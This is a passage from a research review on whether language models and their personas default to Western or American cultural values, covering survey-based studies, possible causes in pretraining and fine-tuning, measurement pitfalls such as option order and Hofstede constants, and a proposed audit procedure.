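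The models answered two questionnaires, 20 times in each condition. One was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about six moral values, including care and purity. The other was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the WVS questions.

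Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to have the same average and spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which after the rescaling is the same as a correlation.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, with no persona, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher on average, even though the comparison with Chinese people used the models' answers in Chinese. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the gap. This WVS comparison excludes five models, including GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, because they refused some questions every time.

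The researchers also told the models they were Chinese or American, and tested each persona in both languages. The table shows how much the similarity rose when each factor, assigned nationality or language, matched the nationality of the people in the comparison.

| What matched the people's nationality | Moral questionnaire | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 0.017 | 0.042 |
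| Nationality of the persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country of the developer | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Switching from an American persona to a Chinese one raises the similarity to Chinese people and lowers the similarity to Americans. On the WVS questions, this narrows the gap between the two similarities by about 0.08 (twice 0.038). Changing the developer's country narrows it by less than 0.02.

The factors also interacted, but not consistently. On the moral questionnaire, a matching persona worked slightly better when the developer came from the same country. On the WVS questions it worked slightly worse, so a Chinese persona helped American models a little more than Chinese ones. Also using the matching language partly offset this difference.

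The result for the moral questionnaire needs some caution because even the average of the Chinese participants' answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. We should therefore expect any typical set of answers to this questionnaire to show some resemblance to Americans. But the gap was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. The WVS questions did not have this problem.

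Care accounted for about a third of the moral gap, more than any other value. The models and the Americans rated care highly, while the Chinese participants rated it only average. On the WVS questions, the models shared Americans' greater acceptance of homosexuality and casual sex, and their disapproval of corporal punishment. The study included only two nationalities, so the models could be just as close to Canadians or the Dutch.

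These results make it unlikely that the developer's nationality determines the default. China requires its developers to build in socialist values, yet the models still leaned Western. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.1's default answers were the closest to the United States in Luther and Brown's study.

The study does not rule out causes that Chinese and American developers share, and Haslett and colleagues suggest three. Both groups train their models on web text, about half of which is in English by one estimate. Some Chinese models may have learned from the outputs of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, which could raise the models' ratings for care. The study tested none of these explanations, and learning from American models would not explain where those models got their values.

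Indian models give a similar result. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) put 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree to 11 models, six of them developed for India. None of the six leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned significantly towards American opinion. Sarvam-M, for example, gave a 98% probability to the answer that military rule would be "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose.

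Several of the Indian models started as global ones, which makes the comparison closer to an experiment. Sarvam-M leaned further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was built from, so extra training in Indian languages didn't give it Indian opinions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of Indian cultural material, especially in pretraining, but they did not test that explanation by training a model on more of it.

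### The share of English and American text

If the default comes from the amount of text, the countries that appear most often in the training data should also dominate the model's answers. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, found this pattern for food and clothing in OLMo-7B. Across 110 cultures, the model produced more items it had memorised as typical of a culture when that culture appeared often in its pretraining text, and it produced none for some rarely mentioned cultures. It also suggested very common items whatever the culture. This is a correlation in one model, and it doesn't cover beliefs.

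Frequency in the training data is only part of the explanation, even for names of things and people. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested models on 58,086 such names from Arab and Western cultures. The performance gap between the two cultures was larger in Arabic than in English. In Arabic, high frequency made some names harder for the models, because a frequent Arabic name is often also an ordinary word with other meanings. Adding more Arabic text would not necessarily fix this problem.

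It is also hard to say how American the text is. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label the cultural content of several public training datasets. From CulturaX, a large collection of web pages, they sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, which greatly understates the dominance of English. In that sample, India came up more often than any other country, including the United States. Among the English documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18% concerned the United States, 8% India and 4% the United Kingdom. These figures show what the documents are about, not who wrote them, so a British tourist's account of Delhi counts as Indian.

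Two experiments directly varied the languages that models were trained on. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that were identical except for their training text and random starting point. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between pairs of opposites, such as "individual" and "collective". The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than the English-only models differed from each other, even when both kinds were trained on the same amount of English.

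This is good evidence that the mix of languages changes a model's associations in English. It doesn't show that more English makes a persona more Western, because the models were too small to answer surveys and the researchers didn't classify the shifts by culture.

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) measured values in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They gave an older model, mT5, extra training in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, using translations of the same Wikipedia articles, Bible passages and Quran passages. They then asked it simplified WVS questions in 13 languages, including Farsi and Korean. Depending on the set-up, between 7% and 43% of its answers changed. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language, so most also occurred with another language. Because the content was the same in every language, the study didn't measure the effect of Koreans and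 Iranians writing about different things, which may matter more than the language itself.

### Training after the base model

Comparing a base model with its finished version shows what the later stages of training add. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* did this with 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how many percentage points more similar Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries.

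| Compared with | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model had matched Nigerians better than Americans, and later training reversed this. The other models followed similar trends. Their match with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States, so the shift seems to be toward Western countries in general more than toward the United States specifically. Some of the change may also come from the base models' poor grasp of multiple-choice questions, which could also have made BLOOM look less WEIRD.

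This comparison used models that other people had trained, so it can't show which part of the later training was responsible. The raters' preferences are an obvious possibility. During preference training, a reward model often scores replies in place of the raters. The reward model for Starling, one of the chat models in the study, gave higher scores to a chatbot that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country. Its ranking of countries, based on questions such as which has the best flag, correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions of those countries in a 2017 poll.

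Yet Starling did not adopt this ranking, and the views it expressed about other countries stayed close to its base model's. A reward model that reflects American preferences is therefore not enough to produce a chat model with the same preferences. In addition, GPT-4 rather than American workers supplied the ratings for three of the four chat models that had gone through preference training.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on different sets of example replies, then tracked the models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of staying neutral on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on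 another set, Alpaca, hardly changed the model's neutrality but made it more supportive of immigration.

Preference training usually changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that expressed different values, preference training could change the model's stances too. These causal results show that a model can acquire stances from another model's replies, which Haslett and colleagues suspected had happened with Chinese models. But Bhatia and colleagues measured support for policies, not closeness to any country.

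Supervised fine-tuning also had the largest effect on the variety of personas' answers. Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B at successive stages of training, using personas with a stated country. The base model's answers varied about 1.2 times as much as real people's, for both WEIRD and other countries. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio fell to 0.81 for WEIRD countries and 0.43 for the rest, and the later stages barely changed it. Some of the base model's variety was probably noise, since its errors were larger. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the gap between the two groups of countries was small, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave non-Western personas with less variety.

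Later training doesn't shift every model in the same direction either. When Borah and colleagues compared base and finished models, the finished Llama and Qwen models gave more weight to personal preference, while the finished DeepSeek and Mistral models gave more weight to cultural norms.

Another possibility is that later training contains too little about culture to correct what the base model learned. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of their pretraining sample, but in only 12% of the requests in a fine-tuning dataset and under 1% of a dataset for training reasoning. These figures don't show how the data affects a model. Further training a small model on just the cultural examples raised its accuracy on a test of etiquette in different countries by only 0.2 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they kept all the examples and labelled each one with details such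 as its culture, place and topic, which raised accuracy by 8 points. Labels showing where examples come from may matter more than the number of cultural examples.

The effects of pretraining and later training are hard to separate by studying finished models. Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly to separate them. They reasoned that local values in those languages would point to pretraining, and American values to later training, which is mostly in English. Most of their models did look more American in Dutch, but pretraining text is also mostly English, so either stage could explain the result.

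### Does the model work in English internally?

A model asked a question in Dutch may convert it into something close to English, work out the answer, and convert the answer back into Dutch. If the English-like form carries American associations, a Dutch-speaking persona could end up with American values.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) looked for English words inside models that were writing in other languages. It used the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model's internal numbers are closest to after each layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced the French ones. In Mandarin, the same thing happened for 71% of the words from Gemma 2 27B, 69% from Mixtral, 55% from Llama and 41% from Aya, which had the most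 multilingual training of the four.

Finding English words inside a model does not prove that the model relies on them, because researchers can often decode information that a model doesn't use (*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, 2026). Schut and colleagues have some evidence that models do rely on them, since steering vectors made from English text changed the topic of a Dutch or French sentence more reliably than vectors made from Dutch or French. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), however, cites 2025 work in which models developed shared internal representations that depended little on the mix of languages in their training.

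None of this work tests values. A model could use English words internally without adopting the values common among English speakers, and while still keeping track that the speaker is Dutch. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that answers to WVS questions varied almost as much between languages as between stated nationalities. If everything passed through one American set of associations, the language of the prompt should hardly affect a persona's answers. Processing through English may contribute to the default, but for now that is a guess based on how models handle words.

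Even a model that represents a culture well may not express it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) contrasts two possible failures. A model may internally confuse a less documented culture with a dominant one, or it may represent that culture separately but suppress it when choosing words. Both could happen in the same model, and better prompts seem more likely to help with suppression than with confusion.

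### American fields in persona templates

Sometimes the prompt supplies the American background. Many researchers create personas by filling in a form. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* starts with age, sex, race and state from US census data, and has a model generate the rest. One example is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan whose profile includes his race, US citizenship, private healthcare and non-veteran status.

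These fields are reasonable in that study, which simulates American elections and opinion polls and draws 1,000 people from each state. They cause problems when someone reuses the form for a persona who could be from anywhere. Deleting "state" and "citizenship" removes the stated country, but the form still looks American if it includes race and veteran status. The permitted answers can also make it look American, because the study's categories for occupation and other attributes come from the US Census Bureau.

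It is uncertain how much such fields change a persona's values. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word, such as "lira", made models give more Turkish answers, so "veteran status" could plausibly make them give more American ones. A direct test would give a model the same persona with and without the American fields and compare its survey answers. Templates can explain only part of the default, because the "average human being" in Tao and colleagues' study had no race, state or veteran status and still answered much like a northern European.

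## Do value surveys measure a real default or the form of the question?

Most of the evidence for a Western default comes from models' answers to survey questions. A person who rates the importance of God at 9 will usually give a similar rating if the interviewer reverses the order of the options. If a model's rating changes with the order, the rating may reflect the list more than the persona, and the model's position on a map of cultures is weak evidence of a cultural default.

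### Stability, extrapolation and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the broadest criticism of these surveys. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large for stability, extrapolability and steerability, three properties that survey studies tend to assume. Stability means that a model's apparent culture stays the same when only the format of a question changes. Extrapolability means that a match with a culture on a few topics predicts a match on others. Steerability means that a model answers like people from a country when a prompt tells it to.

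The stability test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. The options appeared in ascending or descending order, and the model had to answer with either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of the step from one option to the next. Reversing the options or changing the response type often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114.

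Part of the cause may be that models sometimes favour the first option, a problem that *LLMs and Cultural Values* also describes. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias but doesn't reveal an opinion. A model that always picks the first option scores 0 in one order and 1 in the other, and its average of 0.5 can be mistaken for a moderate opinion.

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences the models had not stated. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into 600 pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated both letters in each pair. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had an effect of 0.770 on long-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach had effects of 0.29 to 0.37 on three of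 the dimensions. Khan and colleagues regard these roles as interchangeable, but a recruiter and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter, so some of that effect may not be noise.

Researchers tested extrapolation by having each model answer the VSM as people from 13 of 65 countries. They grouped the simulated countries by all six Hofstede scores, then by every smaller set of scores. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, to measure how well the groupings agreed. Agreement was close to chance when the smaller set had only a few scores. It rose above 0.8 when the smaller set had most of the six, partly because the two sets then overlapped heavily.

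Hofstede's human scores showed the same pattern, so it is not unique to models. Different models also answered for different countries in the test, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries. The test does justify a narrower warning that an accountant persona with an American level of individualism may not have an American attitude to authority.

In the steerability test, the models answered the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the real people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. Both ratios are above 1, so by this measure, people from another country matched a country's answers better on average than a model answering as its people.

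The first ratio, 6.14, is suspiciously high. If the countries' standard deviation is 0.114, two countries are typically about 0.16 apart on a question (0.114 × √2), and 6.14 times that is almost the whole length of the scale. Picking options at random would produce an error of only about 0.4. Unless the study calculated the two figures on different scales, something other than poor cultural knowledge must have contributed to the ratio. The ratio of 1.94 is more credible, but it is also hard to generalise, because Daryani and colleagues got much better results from newer models that estimated a population's answers.

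### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues also showed how much a conclusion can depend on one missing option. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Their questions made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option for no preference, GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

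The two results are compatible. A model could be trained to treat all lives as equal and still have a slight leaning that decides the answer when equality isn't an option. But a ranking of nationalities is a poor description of a model that chooses "no preference" whenever that option is offered. Some survey questions also force a choice. The map's question about trust offers only two answers, so even a persona with no settled view must pick one.

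### Noise in a model's position

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of a model's answer is noise. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. In an invented example, if a model's rating of God varies by 0.3 over repeats and 0.9 over wordings, and the models' average ratings vary by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. The actual ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o.

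A question can have a low ratio even when some models answer it unreliably. The question about homosexuality had a typical ratio of only 0.57 because several models always gave the maximum rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. When it is high, a question cannot reliably distinguish GPT-4o from Mistral, but it may still distinguish both from Egypt. The data can therefore show a general Western lean even when they are too noisy to identify the country nearest to a particular model. On average, both friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards secular and self-expression values, so the lean does not depend on the neutral tone that most studies use.

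Refusals also leave gaps in the data. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training in Arabic, refused the one about national pride. Countries disagree strongly on these subjects, so the missing answers are among the most informative. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make its answers less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad did this by asking about "the role of God", the question fell from sixth to last in reliability among the ten.

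How a researcher gets answers from a model also affects the results. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the average squared difference between the models' answers and people's. On the same measure, Americans and Britons differed by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069, the largest difference between any two countries in the study.

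When a Mistral model gave reasons first and Libovický sampled many answers, they differed from Americans' answers by 0.022, about as much as two Western countries differ from each other. When the model gave reasons but always chose its most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, well over twice that between Germans and Iranians. Tao and colleagues also used the most probable next word, but did not ask for reasons. Newer models may be less sensitive to whether answers are sampled or built from the most probable words.

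Libovický also checked whether the models' opinions correlate the way people's do. In some societies, for example, people who want a stronger role for religion may also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and compared the resulting patterns. The distance between human populations' patterns was 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between the models' patterns and people's was about 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral set-up with the best average match to Americans was 1.62 from them on this measure. A persona can therefore give typical American answers to individual questions but combine them more rigidly than Americans do.

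### The constant in Hofstede's scores

A separate objection is that a model's distance from a country on Hofstede's indices depends partly on an arbitrary number. Researchers choose constants for these indices, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that nobody has reported the constants used for the published country scores.

Luther and Brown's scores for Claude Opus 4 show how much the choice of constant can matter. The model scored 26.10 on power distance, compared with published scores of 40 for the United States and 95 for Saudi Arabia. Its differences on the other five indices add up to 99.90 from the United States and 77.90 from Saudi Arabia. The table shows the effect of raising the power distance constant by 40 points.

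| Constant for power distance | Claude's score | Distance from United States | Distance from Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 26.10 | 13.90 + 99.90 = 113.80 | 68.90 + 77.90 = 146.80 |
| 40 points higher | 66.10 | 26.10 + 99.90 = 126.00 | 28.90 + 77.90 = 106.80 |

The nearer country changes from the United States to Saudi Arabia, even though Claude's answers stay the same. Any increase of more than 30.4 points has this effect. That is a large adjustment, but the formula allows it. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left the constants at zero because their models' scores were too spread out for any constant to bring them all between 0 and 100.

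This weakens Luther and Brown's ranking of six countries, in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and their finding that French personas were closer to the United States than to France. It also weakens the thresholds for alignment with China in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. Libovický says the study by Sukiennik and colleagues, which ranked the United States first, also uses absolute differences from Hofstede's scores.

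The Inglehart-Welzel map and direct comparisons of answers to WVS or Pew questions have no such free constant. GPT-4 was near Australia on the map but nearest to Iran on Hofstede's indices. This conflict may therefore come partly from the constants, in which case the map is the better guide.

Some comparisons between countries avoid the problem because adding the same number to every country's score doesn't change their results. Examples are Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations and Masoud and colleagues' test of how countries rank on each index. But both need answers for several countries, so they can't place a single persona with no nationality.

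### Comparing a model with its own personas

*Calibrated to Whom?* compares JEV's default with JEV's own American and Saudi personas, so any effect that is the same for all of them cancels out. Across eight versions of the request in two languages, the default was closer to the American personas in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was the third-person request in Arabic.

Two of the versions differed only in the order of the answer levels, the kind of change that often shifted models' answers in Khan and colleagues' study. On the line from American (0) to Saudi (1), reversing the order moved JEV's default position from −0.04 to −0.05 in English and from 0.00 to −0.01 in Arabic. At least in this model, listing one end of the scale first did not cause the American lean.

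The figure of 15 out of 16 is weaker evidence about personas than about the bare model, because only four of the combinations mentioned an unknown respondent, and three of those leaned American. The method also cannot show how closely the default matches real Americans.

Averaging over many questions offers another defence. When Liu and colleagues changed the format of their prompts, the scores for how well models matched different countries stayed highly correlated across formats. A change of format can alter many individual answers without changing which countries a model matches best, particularly if it moves the model closer to or farther from all of them at once. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also cites Moore and colleagues, who found larger models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics.

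### Scenarios in place of survey questions

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tests models by having them make decisions instead of rating values. For example, the question about religion is replaced by a scenario in which a company proposes to swap religious holidays for elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash draft scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal disputes for the ten map questions, and selected 600. They used half of them to test three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

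They read the model's probabilities for the two options directly, without having it write a reply:

score = probability of secular option / (probability of secular option + probability of traditional option)

If the model gives the secular option a probability of 0.6 and the traditional one 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Questions on the other axis are scored the same way, with self-expression in place of secular values. The researchers then converted the scores to the survey's scales and placed the model on the map.

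Direct questions had put all three models in the Western part of the map, but the answers were obviously distorted. Llama refused 10% of the questions when the prompt named a country and 30% when it also described that country's values. About 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. The scenarios moved all three models further towards secular and self-expression values. This suggests that refusals and cautious middling answers can hide part of the default instead of creating it.

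Dang and colleagues also gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and matching scenarios. People's survey answers were significantly correlated with their scenario choices for six of the ten topics, most strongly for the importance of God (0.65). The correlation for trust was negative (−0.30), so a significant result did not always mean that the scenario measured the same thing as the question. Answers and choices were not significantly correlated for happiness, petitions, national pride or national aims. In the happiness scenarios, for instance, people had to choose between happiness and duty, and a happy person could still choose duty.

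The method therefore replaces some problems with others. The human positions on the map come from survey answers and the models' positions come from scenarios, so the distance between a model and a country mixes two kinds of measurement. Offering only two options also leaves no room for indifference, which was the fault in the study of human lives. A model's probabilities for the first word of a reply can also favor a different answer from the one it writes. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites mismatch rates above 50% for some models.

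### From survey answers to written text

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that people's answers to value questionnaires can predict their behavior in many situations. There is much weaker evidence that models' answers predict theirs. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. He asked 25 models each question 30 times, then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing.

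The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's judgements was 0.09, which is not clearly different from zero. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40. Using other models as judges can hide this mismatch. For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with other models' judgements but at only 0.18 with people's.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. When models answered a detailed questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but still predicted behaviour on a test of honesty. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*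 (2026) describes a comparison by Shen and colleagues of three ways to measure models' values. All three were sensitive to small changes in the input, and their results correlated only weakly with what models did in scenarios involving those values.

None of this rules out a shared Western default in writing. Contreras's correlations measure whether models that differ in their self-reports also differ in their behaviour, so if every model gave secular survey answers and wrote secular characters, the correlation could still be near zero. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which examined written responses, found mostly secular and self-expression values.

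Any prediction about a particular persona remains doubtful. An accountant persona that rates obedience as unimportant in a survey might still defer to the boss in a story. Testing this would require giving the same persona both tasks in separate conversations and having people from several countries judge the story.

### How to audit a persona's default

Someone who wants to know which culture a model supplies for "an accountant" could proceed as follows.

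1. Choose the questions, countries, wordings and scoring before seeing any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, because with so many possible formats a researcher can find one that supports almost any conclusion.

2. Write matched personas that differ only in nationality: the accountant with no country, and the same accountant from each of seven or so countries. Include the United States, another English-speaking country and a northern European one, since an American default is otherwise indistinguishable from a Western one. Vary age and gender in the same way for every country. Test the bare model separately.

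3. Use about ten wordings, with different tones, both orders of the options and, where possible, versions with and without a neutral option. Keep the survey's own phrasing of the question itself. Count refusals separately instead of replacing them with the midpoint.

4. Repeat the test in several languages, with native speakers checking the translations. Report each language separately, because for a persona with no stated country the language is itself a cue. Putting the persona description in one language and the questions in another shows which of them is responsible for a change.

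5. Sample each answer many times at the settings people normally use. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples. With eight personas, ten wordings, three languages and ten questions, that makes 240,000 answers. The JEV study collected 288,000 for about $5.50, although models that write text usually cost more.

6. Compare the accountant with no country first with the model's other accountants, then with survey data from real people, preferably of similar age and education. The first comparison shows which of its own nationalities the default resembles, and the second shows whether those portrayals are accurate. With Hofstede's questionnaire, use only comparisons in which the constants cancel.

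7. Give the same personas an open-ended task, such as a scene in which the accountant finds a superior's mistake. Have people from the countries concerned judge the results without knowing which prompt produced them.

8. Report the spread over wordings, languages and repeats alongside every average. Nguyen and Ahmad would leave out questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1, but in their data that removes a typical model's answers to four of the ten questions, so it is safer to give the results both with and without them. Suppose the accountant with no country is 0.9 units from the model's Dutch accountant, 1.1 from its American one and 3.0 from its Egyptian one, and each distance varies by about 0.5 between wordings (invented figures). The auditor can then say that the default is closer to the two Western personas than to the Egyptian one, but not that it is Dutch.
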